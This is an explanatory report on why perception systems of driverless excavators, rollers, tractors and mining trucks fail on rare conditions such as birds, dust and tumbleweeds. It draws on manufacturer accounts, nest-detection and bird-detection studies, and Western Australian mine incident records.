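# Rare Conditions in Autonomous Construction and Off-Road Machinery, and Why Perception Systems Fail on Them

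## Autonomous work machines, their sensors and what counts as a rare condition

Autonomous work machines are excavators, bulldozers, rollers, haul trucks and tractors that dig, push, compact, carry or till with nobody in the cab. Each has a perception system, the sensors and software that detect, locate and track what is around it. Engineers train much of that software on recorded examples, but working sites often present things the recordings lacked, such as a tumbleweed rolling across the haul road, a bird that keeps flying at a sensor, or a dust cloud about the size of a pickup. The machine may then stop unnecessarily, or it may keep moving towards something it should have stopped for. The second error is far worse and often harder to notice, because usually no collision follows.

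### The machines, and where they run without a driver

An excavator digs with a bucket on a jointed arm and swings its upper body to unload, so it can hit things on every side without driving. A bulldozer, or dozer, pushes soil with a blade. A roller drives back and forth over loose soil or asphalt in overlapping strips until the layer is firm. Haul trucks are either rigid or articulated, and articulated trucks have a joint between the tractor and the dump body. Jalopnik's *This Is The Heavy Construction Equipment Required To Build A Modern Highway* matches rigid trucks to smooth haul roads and articulated trucks to rough terrain. On farms, the usual candidate for automation is a tractor pulling a tillage implement across an open field.

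Mines are far ahead of building sites in using autonomous machines. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia, 78 converted trucks have driven more than 12.1 million kilometres without drivers, according to company figures (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*). The Chinese supplier CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 autonomous mining trucks by August 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Another supplier, Eacon, reports over 3,100 trucks in more than 40 large mines (UA.News, *SANY deploys 60 autonomous electric dump trucks at a mine in Tibet*). The CiDi and Eacon figures are suppliers' totals, and not every shipped truck is in use, but the scale is still thousands of machines.

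In construction, Bedrock Robotics (2026), a San Francisco company with founders from the robotaxi firm Waymo, announced on August 17 that its excavators were digging on customers' sites with no operator aboard. It named three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada, a large earthwork site in Texas, and a civil job of 1.2 million cubic yards with Zachry Construction. It did not say how many machines were at work. Bedrock's technology chief, Kevin Peterson, said in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) that the machines clear earth, cut and fill, and make rough cuts ahead of finer work, and that an excavator "calls home" if it gets stuck. The company was then deploying only new machines that it had equipped and tested itself. In late October it raised another $600 million, according to *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation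 for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Two Years After It Started, Self-Driving Excavators Venture Bedrock Robotics Is Worth* names an Arizona contractor, Haydon, as its newest partner. The Swiss building firm KIBAG put an autonomous excavator from Develon and Gravis Robotics into practical use in June, according to Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving*.

Autonomous rollers have spread further, probably because compaction is so repetitive. Customers of the retrofit company Bluelight Machines have compacted more than a billion square feet autonomously, according to *Bluelight Expands Retrofit Autonomy to Volvo Articulated Trucks, Cat Rollers* (Waldschmidt, 2026). *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) describes a new runway in Puerto Rico where one operator supervises three rollers.

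The big manufacturers are mostly still preparing. Caterpillar presented a planned range of autonomous excavators, loaders, haul trucks, dozers and compactors in January 2026 but gave no date for selling them, as Pit & Quarry noted in *Caterpillar expands push on autonomy at ConExpo* (2026). For dozers, the public showing was a company video of a D5 model working with an empty cab, according to Equipment World's *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES (Video)*. In November, Komatsu and the software firm TIER IV began jointly developing driverless systems for three dump truck models meant for quarries and construction sites. The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* notes that the partners have disclosed no test data or trial locations.

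Bedrock's excavators have worked without operators for less than four months, while autonomous mining trucks have been driving for years, so most evidence about rare conditions comes from mines. Those findings apply fairly well to an articulated truck on a large earthwork job, but less well to an excavator, which works in one spot with its own arm moving through its field of view.

### What each sensor measures and what spoils it

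A camera records the light that reaches each pixel. The image is detailed but contains no direct measure of distance, and a small object nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one far away. Low sun, deep shadow, darkness, fog and mud on the lens all degrade the image.

A stereo camera measures distance by comparing images from two lenses a fixed distance apart. A near point shifts more between the left and right images than a far one, and its distance is Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing of the lenses and d the shift in pixels. The same error in d causes a larger distance error at longer range. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 metres, an error of half a pixel misplaces a point at 10 metres by about 17 centimetres and a point at 50 metres by about 4 metres. The software also has to find the same point in both images, which is hard on smooth, freshly graded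 soil. A knock that slightly shifts one lens relative to the other makes every distance measurement wrong.

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 67 nanoseconds has hit something 10 metres away, and many thousands of pulses a second build up a cloud of 3D points. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but dust interferes with it. The grains reflect part of each pulse, and dense dust can produce points in mid-air while hiding whatever is behind it. Uchiito, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robotics Under Construction*, used data from a Komatsu tracked carrier to make a 3D map of a site, and a whirlwind of dust appeared in the map even though they had run a filter to remove stray points. Fog, rain, snow and a dirty sensor window also weaken lidar. Bare ground can cause false readings too. Lidar News' *Heavy Equipment LiDAR* (2025) mentions deep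 ruts, along with dust, as a source of false alarms that Caterpillar needs special software to filter.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, along with its speed towards or away from the sensor. The waves are far longer than a dust grain is wide, so they pass through dust and fog with little loss, but their length also makes the image coarse. A steel container's much stronger echo can hide a person standing beside it, and reflections off metal surfaces can make an object appear where there is none.

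A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which depends mainly on how warm a surface is, so people and animals stand out on a cold night even without lighting. On a hot afternoon, when the soil is about as warm as skin, they may hardly stand out, while sun-baked rocks and exhaust pipes appear bright. Heavy rain and fog absorb much of the radiation.

Manufacturers mix these sensors to suit the job. Lidar News reports that Komatsu's mining trucks combine satellite positioning, cameras, radar and lidars that have self-cleaning windows. John Deere relies mainly on cameras in open fields and adds lidar in orchards. A mix helps only if someone has decided in advance what the machine should do when the sensors disagree. If the lidar detects what looks like a solid shape and the radar detects nothing, the shape may be dust, or it may be a stack of dry timber, which reflects radio waves poorly.

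### From sensor data to a stop

In simplified form, the path from a measurement to a halt has six steps:

1. The sensors measure the surroundings many times a second.
2. A filter discards points and pixels that look like noise, such as dust or raindrops.
3. An object detector, which is a trained model, marks objects in the remaining data and gives each a class and a confidence score.
4. Fusion software merges the results from all sensors into one picture around the machine.
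5. A tracker links detections from one moment to the next and estimates where each object is heading.
6. A planner compares those paths with the machine's own and orders it to continue, slow down or stop.

These boundaries are less clear in actual products. Bedrock describes a single end-to-end model that covers perception, planning and motion. *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a John Deere manager, describes a neural network on autonomous tractors that takes a fraction of a second to classify what the cameras pick up and determine whether the area is safe to drive over.

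A perception system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a report of an obstacle that is absent or harmless, and a halt it causes is called a nuisance stop. A missed detection is a failure to report a real obstacle. The Deere manager's example shows how the two are linked. A tractor has to tell an object blowing across the field from an animal in its path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector gives a windblown feed sack a score of 0.40 as a possible animal and a calf lying in the stubble 0.35. If the tractor stops only for scores above 0.5, it doesn't stop for the sack, but it also runs over the calf. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 spares the calf but makes the tractor stop for every such sack. No threshold gets both right, because the sack scores higher than the calf, and only a better sensor or detector can change that order.

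Waiting for more data involves the same trade-off. Dust drifts and thins, so a system that requires half a second of consistent detections will make fewer nuisance stops. But the machine keeps moving during that half second, before it starts to brake. Komatsu's tracked carrier travels 1.4 metres at its top speed of 10 km/h, and Caterpillar's largest trucks travel 9 metres at the 40 miles per hour that Lidar News gives for them.

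### Edge cases, the long tail and four kinds of rare condition

An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limits of what a system was designed and trained for. Those limits are part of the machine's operating domain, which covers the site, weather, speed, tasks and traffic in which it is meant to work. Edge cases are usually rare, but common conditions can also be edge cases. Dust appears hourly on a dry site, yet it is an edge case for a detector trained on clean images of city streets. A fire engine rarely visits a site, but a detector trained on trucks will most likely recognise it, so the visit is probably not an edge case.

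The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. If, for example, there were 1,000 kinds of odd event, each occurring on average once in 10,000 machine-hours, one machine would encounter some odd event every ten hours, or roughly once a shift. It would encounter any particular kind only about once in five years of single-shift work. A crew can therefore see its machine have trouble with an odd event every day while the engineers still have almost no recordings of any single cause.

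It helps to sort rare conditions by what is unusual about them, since the remedies differ.

- **An unfamiliar object.** The thing itself is missing from the training data, or nearly so: a tumbleweed, a loose tarpaulin, a surveyor's drone. Uchiito and colleagues found their camera model prone to false positives because the class "obstacle" had to cover such a wide variety of things.
- **A familiar object in an unfamiliar setting or motion.** The detector knows people, but mostly upright ones, and this one is crouching in a trench. It may know birds as specks crossing the sky, and this one is flying straight at the lens.
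- **Degraded sensing.** Everything on site is ordinary, and dust, glare, fog or mud has spoiled the data.
- **A fault or change in the machine itself.** A bent bracket points the lidar two degrees too low, or a mechanic fits a bigger bucket that now fills part of the image. On the Komatsu carrier the upper body rotates, and the system has no direct measurement of its angle to the tracks.

More training pictures of tumbleweeds may fix a perception system's errors on tumbleweeds, but they won't help with a muddy lens. A rare condition can also be of two kinds at once. For example, a bird close to a lidar window is both an animal moving oddly and a partial blockage of the sensor.

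### How a work site differs from a road

Most detection software, and most of the research behind it, was developed for public roads, where the surface stays the same. Construction machines change the surface as part of their work. Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) observes that each bucketful alters the terrain that the excavator's software must interpret on the next pass. Uchiito and colleagues think a site map may need updating as often as every hour, and note that a heavy vehicle can change the ground enough to make the map outdated just by driving over it.

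Work sites have no lanes or kerbs to show the software where driving is allowed. A puddle can be an obstacle on one site and part of the route on another. A pile of dirt may block the way in the morning and be gone by noon. The machine also causes much of its own poor visibility, because its tracks and bucket raise dust that blinds its sensors, often when it is working hardest.

The size of these machines also makes sensors harder to place than on cars. The tracked carrier is 6 metres long and 3.2 metres high. Sensors near the top leave blind spots close to the machine, and sensors near the bottom collect mud. On an excavator, the arm blocks part of the view from sensors mounted in between.

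Work machines have two advantages over road vehicles. The first is low speed, since a roller or tracked carrier moving at walking or jogging pace can stop within a short distance. This is less true of trucks, as an articulated HM400 weighs up to 75 tonnes and reaches 30 to 50 km/h. The second is controlled access. A site manager can decide who comes in, brief them and give them equipment, and Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver* calls a building site much easier to automate than the open road.

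The first version of the Komatsu carrier relies on control of access instead of sensor-based safety functions, which its developers deliberately left out. People and machines on the site carry satellite positioning devices, and the fleet software pauses the carrier when one of them enters its zone. Most workers also have a remote stop button. Such a carrier will never halt for a dust cloud, but it will also never halt for a deer or for a visitor whose device has a flat battery. Bedrock's excavators, by contrast, work among other equipment without barriers and stop when a person or unauthorised object comes too close. This approach depends entirely on perception, so rare conditions matter more.

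### What each kind of evidence can establish

Field reports from contractors, journalists or manufacturers can establish that something happens, but they seldom show how often. For example, Bluelight's figures in Waldschmidt show that its rollers have logged more than 300,000 object detections and 60,000 safety stops, for people, trucks, cones and grade stakes among other things. Over the billion square feet they have rolled, that is about one stop for every 17,000 square feet, so stopping is routine. The company does not say how many of the stops were unnecessary, and no one can work it out from the totals. It also reports zero injuries, but not the hours worked or the number of people nearby, which a risk estimate would need.

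Incident records from regulators and mine operators are more informative about causes because somebody investigated the incidents. They mostly cover events that hurt people or broke equipment, so a truck that stops forty times a day because of dust may never appear in them.

In a field trial, engineers drive a real machine at known objects and count the detections, which gives a detection rate for those objects in that day's conditions. The weakness of this method is that engineers can only test objects they have thought of, and they can't stage everything they think of. Uchiito and colleagues warn that testing rare but critical situations on active sites would expose workers to unacceptable risk, and they argue for realistic simulation instead.

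Benchmarks are the fairest way to compare detectors because they run different programs on the same labelled recordings. However, they don't account for braking, mud or the detection threshold the manufacturer chose. There are also few public recordings of active construction sites, and existing off-road collections group construction vehicles together as heavy machinery.

Engineers can calculate how many hours a machine must run without failure to support a claimed failure rate. These calculations usually assume that future operating conditions will resemble past ones, but an excavator trained only in a dry Nevada summer may have to work in mud the next winter.

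## Reports of birds and other animals around autonomous machines

Nobody appears to have published a measured case of a bird or other animal repeatedly stopping a driverless construction machine. The closest is John Deere's account of its autonomous farm tractor, which includes no counts. The other evidence consists of a few anecdotes about mining trucks and cars, and two studies that measured nests or birds but not a working machine.

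### Deere's tractors and the birds that stayed

Deere's 8R tractor pulls a chisel plough with nobody in the cab. Jorge Heraud, who ran automation and autonomy at Deere's Blue River subsidiary, told Miller (2023) in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* that the company had not expected so many birds. He said the tractor kept stopping because something was in front of it, "and the birds were staying." Joe Liefer, a Deere product manager, had described the same problem eight months earlier in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Deere Advances In-Field Autonomy* (2022). He said the tractor would stop for a bird flying in front of it, and that Deere had to train the system on birds and night-time insects.

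The tractor's design explains the stops. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022), a neural network assigned every pixel to one of five categories: ground, sky, trees, large objects, and the implement behind the tractor. Large objects included animals, vehicles, buildings and rocks, but there was no separate category for birds. The tractor halted for any unknown object within about 10 metres. Trade Farm Machinery's *Deere unveils autonomous tractor* also describes an anomaly detector that stops the machine for objects outside its normal classes. A bird close to the cameras could therefore cause a stop whether the software classed it as a large object or failed to recognise it.

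Deere responded by adding an image class called "floaters" and instructing the machine to keep driving when birds are in the way, assuming they will fly off. This works for a gull looking for worms, but works badly for a pheasant that stays on her eggs or a chick that can't fly yet. Heraud did not say how often the software mistakes something else for a floater, which matters more for safety than how many birds it recognises.

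Deere could probably count how often its tractors stop for birds, since Miller reports that the company collects image data, with growers' permission, whenever a tractor stops. Miller also reports that fewer than 50 autonomous tractors were working on farms at the time. John Deere (2025) describes a newer system with 16 cameras on the cab roof. A count of bird stops before and after Deere added the floaters class would be the most useful number on this subject, but the company does not seem to have released one.

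Deere's library of 500 million images, about 500,000 of them labelled, also serves its construction equipment, and Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025) reports that the company was testing autonomous machines for quarries. Pictures of birds should help these machines too. The instruction to keep driving is harder to transfer because building sites, unlike fields during tillage, usually have people on them.

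Insects cause a smaller version of the same problem. A moth 3 centimetres across and half a metre from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels spans 60 pixels in the image, as many as a person half a metre wide standing about 8 metres away. Stereo cameras can tell the two apart by distance if they match the moth correctly between the two images. Blue River's Gaurav Bansal told Vision Systems Design that the tractor performs better in the dark because the lighting is consistent. That may well be true on average, but the tractor's lights attract insects.

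### Kangaroos, moose and misjudged distance

In Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022), consultant Jagath Samaraweera says that the company's driverless haul trucks stop to let kangaroos cross the road. Samaraweera also describes seeing a truck at a Canadian site follow a family of moose at a safe speed until they moved out of the way. These anecdotes come from a manufacturer's promotional page, which would probably not mention a truck hitting an animal. The page gives no dates, distances or numbers of encounters.

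They are still plausible, because kangaroos and moose are big. Caterpillar's lidar turns ten times a second and fires its 64 lasers more than a million times a second. If the pulses are spread evenly, each laser fires about once every 0.23 degrees, which puts neighbouring points 20 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres. At that distance, a moose seen from the side returns a dozen points from each laser that sweeps across it, while a magpie returns one or none. At 10 metres the spacing shrinks to 4 centimetres, and the magpie becomes a small cluster of points that the software has to interpret. A truck's success with moose is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to birds.

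An animal's movement can also make the estimate of its distance wrong. In June 2017 Volvo's technical manager in Australia, David Pickett, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that kangaroos caused errors in the large-animal detection system in the company's cars. The system used the ground as its reference, so a kangaroo in mid-hop appeared farther away than it was, and closer again when it landed.

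A single camera at height h can estimate distance by assuming that an object's lowest point touches flat ground. If that point is really at height e, and the object is at distance Z, the software calculates Zh/(h − e) instead of Z. With a car's camera 1.4 metres up, a kangaroo 30 metres away and half a metre off the ground appears to be 47 metres away. If the same camera were 3 metres up, on the cab of a work machine, the kangaroo would appear to be 36 metres away. A low-flying bird produces the same error, which is dangerous because the machine brakes later. Stereo cameras and lidar measure distance without this assumption. Pickett made the remark more than nine years ago, about cars with drivers, so it is poor evidence about any current Volvo. However, a machine that relies on single cameras could still make the mistake.

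Deere's account is the most direct of these, because two people responsible for the tractor described repeated stops that the company then changed its software to prevent. Samaraweera's account of moose is the next most direct, since it concerns a single event that the speaker witnessed. Pickett's account is based on a developer's tests, but of a different kind of vehicle. The statement that Caterpillar's trucks stop for kangaroos is a general remark that doesn't refer to a particular event.

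Public accounts of autonomous construction machines don't mention wildlife. Bedrock Robotics trained its excavator software on tens of thousands of hours of fieldwork and tested it for a year under supervision, so its machines have almost certainly had birds around them. But in the interview *Bedrock Robotics Excavator*, technology chief Kevin Peterson's example of an edge case was a man who walks dogs beside the highway between Dallas and Houston. In MCJ's *Autonomous Construction Sites and AI-Powered Heavy Equipment with Bedrock Robotics* (2025), chief executive Boris Sofman called construction sites much more controlled than city streets. Fast Company describes 30 days of driverless rolling without accidents at an airport extension in Austin, and doesn't mention animals. The lack of reports proves little, because companies have no reason to announce that an animal stopped their machine,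 and Bedrock's driverless digging is only months old.

### Why the same bird comes back

A plough turns up worms and grubs, and gulls and crows learn to follow it. Deere's birds probably stayed for this food, since the company began with autumn tillage, when most birds have finished nesting. A dozer stripping topsoil exposes the same food, but an excavator digging in clay or broken rock exposes much less. A tall machine is also a good perch on flat, open ground, and birds may nest in one that stands idle for a few weeks in spring. No public account seems to describe a bird nesting in a driverless machine.

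Birds with eggs nearby behave differently from other birds. *Bird nest localization system for autonomous mowing machines* (Schuurmans, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes how Dutch meadow birds react to a disturbance. Godwits and oystercatchers may leave while the disturbance is still a few hundred metres away. Lapwings and redshanks tend to walk several metres before taking off, which leads predators away from the nest. Some birds don't leave at all. Volunteers who protect nests told Schuurmans that it was realistic for a bird to take off 2 to 5 metres ahead of a machine, well within the 10 metres at which Deere's tractor stops. Terns and Australian magpies dive at intruders, and such a bird could keep flying at a sensor for as long as it has young to defend.

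Scaring birds away works for a while, but Aberystwyth University's *Robotic options for deterring birds* notes that they get used to most sounds and movements, and that even lasers need random patterns. A driverless roller on a fixed route is very predictable, so birds would probably get used to it too. A vineyard in New York State is developing a mowing robot that also deters birds. SARE's *Integrated Robotic Vineyard Bird Control and Mowing* gives the project's target as an 80% cut in bird activity. The project runs until February 2027.

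A minor fault becomes serious when it keeps recurring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one roller in a fleet of 100 passes a lapwing's nest every four minutes and stops each time the bird gets up. That roller would stop 120 times in an eight-hour shift and get almost nothing done. The fleet average would be only 1.2 stops per machine per day, because the other 99 machines would have no trouble. The problem would last until the eggs hatched, which takes about four weeks for a lapwing.

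The time lost to each stop depends on who has to clear it. Deere has remote staff who review images from a stopped tractor, and Vision Systems Design reports that clearing a false positive takes about 23 seconds. At that rate, clearing the 120 stops would take 46 minutes. If someone on site had to walk over and restart the roller, at three minutes each time, it would take six hours. *Warning*, a help page from the tractor company Sabanto, says customers will need to step in if an object keeps getting closer to the vehicle.

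### Measured work on nests and distant birds

Schuurmans's thesis examines whether an autonomous mower could find nests and steer around them, and compares two methods. One uses a thermal camera to look for the warmth of the eggs. The other uses a colour camera with depth measurement to trace a bird back to where it took off.

For the thermal method, Schuurmans mounted a camera 2.65 metres up on a quad bike and drove at 1 metre per second, about the speed of the mower. The simulated nests held one to five chicken eggs, warmed in a water bath and hidden in the grass. Schuurmans trained the detector on video of such nests and tested it on ten new ones. It found all ten, but also marked one other warm spot as a nest, which would have caused a mower to make a needless detour.

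The detector did less well frame by frame. Across the ten nests, it marked the eggs 983 times and missed them 953 times, or about half the time. It detected one nest, which held a single egg, in only 4 of 196 frames. If the mower had needed five detections before steering away, it would not have avoided that nest. The rule would not have prevented any detours either, because the false spot produced 12 detections. In a separate set of test videos, the detector first marked a nest at an average distance of 1.8 metres. That gives the mower nearly two seconds to respond, but a tracked carrier at 10 km/h would cover the distance in about two-thirds of a second.

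In tests of the bird-following method, a small drone stood in for the bird, and the calculated take-off point was wrong by 0.8 metres on average. Slightly more than half of the detector's detections (905) were false, but none would have caused a detour, because the tracking software discarded anything that barely moved. The camera was stationary in these tests. On the quad bike, the bumpy meadow had shaken it so much that the depth measurements were useless, and a tracked machine on rough fill is unlikely to shake it much less.

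Neither test included the mower, real nests or real birds. Schuurmans avoided real nests because those that remained on the farm needed protection, but eggs warmed in water may cool differently from eggs under a bird. Real eggs are also cold for the first few days, before the parents start to brood. All the thermal recordings come from warm, sunny days. In an earlier drone search of the same farm, about two-thirds of the suspected nests turned out to be bare patches, molehills or fresh dung. Such false detections would be a particular problem on construction sites, which are mostly bare ground.

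The largest relevant collection of bird images, described in *AirBirds* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022), contains 118,312 images taken over a full year by cameras beside an airport runway in Sichuan. The researchers marked 409,967 flying birds in them. The average bird is less than 10 pixels across in an image 1,920 pixels wide. Of the 16 detectors the researchers trained on the images, the best scored 11.9 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that combines what share of the birds a detector finds with what share of its detections are correct.

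That score understates how well the detector would work on a machine. Average precision also requires the predicted box to fit the bird closely, and small errors matter more when the object is small. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, offset by 2 pixels in each direction, share only 47% of their combined area, which fails even the loosest standard of 50% overlap. By that standard alone, the same detector scored 49.5. This is the fairer score for a work machine, which needs to detect that something is there and roughly where.

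A much simpler program, which subtracted each image from the next and marked whatever had changed, found 96% of the birds, compared with 56% for the best detector. However, 42% of its reports were wrong, compared with 32% for the detector. The method needs a stationary camera, because the whole picture changes when the camera moves. It might work on an excavator during a pause, but not while the upper body swings.

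AirBirds also addresses a different problem from Deere's, because an airport needs to find distant birds before a plane reaches them. Through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a gull 40 centimetres across spans 10 pixels at 40 metres. At 10 metres, where Deere's tractor stops, it spans 40 pixels and is fairly easy to detect, but the tractor then has to decide whether the bird matters. The airport images can't help much with that decision, because the cameras were fixed beside the runway rather than mounted on a machine, and the labels don't record which birds would be worth a stop.

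### Lost work, dead animals and missed people

Lost work is the only one of these harms that anyone has documented for a driverless machine. Heraud and Liefer both said that birds stopped Deere's tractors, but neither said how often or for how long.

Collisions that kill animals are very likely, but no public report seems to describe one involving a named autonomous work machine. Schuurmans treats the destruction of nests by driverless mowers as a risk to prevent rather than a measured loss. Such damage would be easy to miss, because a person in the cab may see a bird fly away from a flattened nest, but a driverless machine records nothing unless its software detects the nest. Dutch law prohibits damaging meadow birds' nests, so the operator could break the law without knowing it.

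The worst possibility is that a machine hits a person because its developers designed it to ignore small moving objects. No public case of this is known either. Epiroc, which makes mining equipment, warns that false alarms from collision avoidance systems can lead to "dangerous workarounds", but gives no example of someone hurt as a result. Such an accident could still happen, for example, to a worker standing in a trench with only a helmet, about 25 centimetres wide, showing above the edge. At 10 metres the helmet spans 25 pixels, fewer than the gull's 40, so a filter that removed the gull by size would remove the worker too. Filtering by height above the ground would not distinguish them, because the helmet and a gull that has landed are both at ground level.

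## What incident records from mines and building sites show

Western Australia has the best public record of accidents with driverless work machines, because mine operators there report incidents to the state's safety regulator, which has published short summaries. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a study funded by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) searched the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021. They found 61 incidents with automated equipment, 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs, which bore holes for explosives. Only a handful were clearly caused in part by a failure to detect something. Most of the others began with a wet road, a broken part or a driver who strayed into a truck's path.

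### The 61 incidents in Western Australia

Driverless mining trucks depend less on their sensors than Deere's tractor or Bedrock's excavators do. A central control system gives each truck exclusive use of a stretch of road ahead of it. Vehicles with drivers carry satellite positioning devices, and a screen in the cab shows which stretches are reserved for the driverless trucks. The trucks' lidar and radar are there to detect obstacles the control system doesn't track, such as a fallen rock or a visitor's pickup.

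The table below sorts the incidents by what happened. Haight and Burgess-Limerick's categories cover 47 of the 53 truck incidents, so the other six could be of any kind.

| What happened | Incidents | Part played by perception |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle with a driver entered a truck's path | 18, including 7 collisions | The truck usually detected the vehicle, sometimes too late |
| A truck slid on a wet road | 10 | The sensors did not register that the road was slippery |
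| A mechanical or electrical part failed on a truck | 10 | None reported |
| A truck was in manual mode, once by accident | 4 | None |
| A truck's tyre smoked, or lightning struck the truck | 2 | None |
| A truck hit another or moved unexpectedly after a stop | 3 | Mixed |
| Other truck incidents | 6 | Unknown |
| A drill rig hit or nearly hit something while moving | 6 | Possible, but rarely explained |
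| A drill rig smoked or caught fire | 2 | None |

The best documented of the 18 path conflicts happened in August 2014 at Jimblebar, an iron ore mine owned by BHP. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the control room sent a truck round a turning loop that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not know the truck would turn. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. Marking the loop with cones might have prevented the crash, but a better object detector probably would not have.

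A second collision with a water cart, in March 2016, was closer to a perception failure. The truck braked when the cart came into view, but its wheels locked and the two vehicles touched. The regulator noted that the truck's view was impaired because it was approaching from the cart's off side, but did not explain why that mattered.

The ten wet-road incidents began with a loss of grip. In two of them, both after rain, the truck that lost control hit another driverless truck. In July 2017 an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip. It slowed itself to 9 km/h but drifted off its path, which triggered hard braking, and it slid into the windrow, the ridge of earth along the edge of the road. Engineers concluded that someone had put too much water on the ramp and that the truck had worked as designed. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024),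 in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, suggest that the design may be at fault, since emergency braking isn't necessarily the best response when a truck is already sliding. Lidar measures the shape of a road, which doesn't change when the surface is wet.

Two of the incidents after a stop involved lost communications. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a reversing truck halted when the Wi-Fi dropped out. According to a press account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it when the signal returned, and it stayed put but then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly an error of some kind, which seems right. The lidar seems to have detected the parked truck correctly, but some other part of the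 system overrode or lost the detection.

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes the other case, which put two operators in danger. In December 2019 a trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down, two trucks stopped, and the operators went to drive them away manually. The trucks were only paused, partly because the control system kept a safety zone around the light vehicles nearby. When staff deactivated those vehicles in the system, the zone disappeared and the trucks resumed work. One moved off as an operator was entering the cab. The other sounded its horn and drove forward as the second operator was about to climb aboard, and that operator stepped out of the way.

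The regulator mostly blamed procedure and communications, but also listed the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board. That detection failure matters more for construction than anything else in the 61 incidents, because people on a building site stand next to machines all day, whereas a large mine can keep nearly everyone on foot away from its trucks.

### Tumbleweeds and sudden braking at Jimblebar

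Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied Jimblebar's internal incident database for the five financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was changing from manual to driverless trucks. They found 998 truck incidents, 566 with manual trucks and 432 with driverless ones. An internal database includes much that a regulator never receives. The summaries for the whole state include only 53 driverless incidents over more than eleven years.

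The trucks' sensors could detect an object on the road but could not identify it. The software could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle without a positioning device, so the truck had to brake for all of them. When an object appeared suddenly, the truck braked hard, and Pascoe and colleagues report that a number of trucks slid out of their lanes as a result. An unnecessary stop can therefore be dangerous, because a truck that brakes for a tumbleweed on a wet road may slide into the path of an oncoming truck.

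Pascoe and colleagues do not say how many of these objects were tumbleweeds. In 14 incidents a truck identified an object and stopped suddenly. When they sort all the incidents by hazard, they attribute 47, or 11%, to an obstacle on the road, such as a rock or a windrow. Neither figure separates harmless objects from real obstacles. The largest group was 190 lane departures, caused by wet roads, lost network connections, abrupt changes of speed limit or sudden detections. Tumbleweeds were probably a small part of the total.

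Some trucks also hit things they had detected correctly. The control system relied on a surveyed model of the mine that often lacked freshly dumped material. A truck reversing towards an unsurveyed windrow would detect it and stop, but technicians could see nothing in its path on their screens. Once someone overrode the stop, the truck reversed over the windrow and carried on to its dumping point. Technicians are likely to override a correct stop if they have already cleared many false alarms that shift.

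Haight and Burgess-Limerick wrote that nobody knows whether driverless trucks lose their grip more often than manual ones. Figures from the Jimblebar mine suggest that they did there. The published counts and rates imply about 585,000 hours of manual driving and 499,000 hours of driverless driving. Pascoe and colleagues link 32 manual incidents and 116 driverless ones to road conditions, or 55 and 233 per million hours. Part of this fourfold difference may come from reporting, because a control system registers every lane departure, whereas a driver who drifted half a metre on a wet bend would probably not have reported it. But drivers could see the rain and warn each other by radio, while the driverless trucks kept their speed until someone entered a lower limit.

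### Incident rates, and why they disagree

Two comparisons of incident rates at Jimblebar differ widely. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a fall from 590 incidents per million hours to 51, a reduction of more than 90%. The abstract of the Jimblebar paper gives 968 per million hours for manual trucks and 866 for driverless ones, a difference of 11%.

The first pair compares all the mine's trucks in the 2014 financial year with all its trucks in 2018, and the second compares the two kinds of truck over the whole period. This difference doesn't fully reconcile the pairs. The paper's yearly rates for all trucks are 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but its average over those years is 921. An average can't be higher than every figure that goes into it, so the yearly rates and the average must use different counts of incidents or hours, or one of them is wrong. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

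The figures of 968 and 866 are probably more reliable. Together with the 998 incidents, they imply about 1.08 million hours of driving, which fits the paper's statement that the trucks drove more than a million hours. The 90% fall has no such support, and people should stop quoting it as the effect of automation until someone explains it.

Even the 11% difference needs careful interpretation, because 136 of the 566 manual incidents were injuries to people in or on the truck, mostly from jolts and long hours in the seat. Driverless trucks nearly eliminate such injuries, which is a real benefit but unrelated to how well the trucks avoid obstacles. Without those 136 incidents, the manual rate falls to about 735 per million hours, below the driverless rate of 866. Pascoe and colleagues also classified the incidents themselves, using short written descriptions from a single mine.

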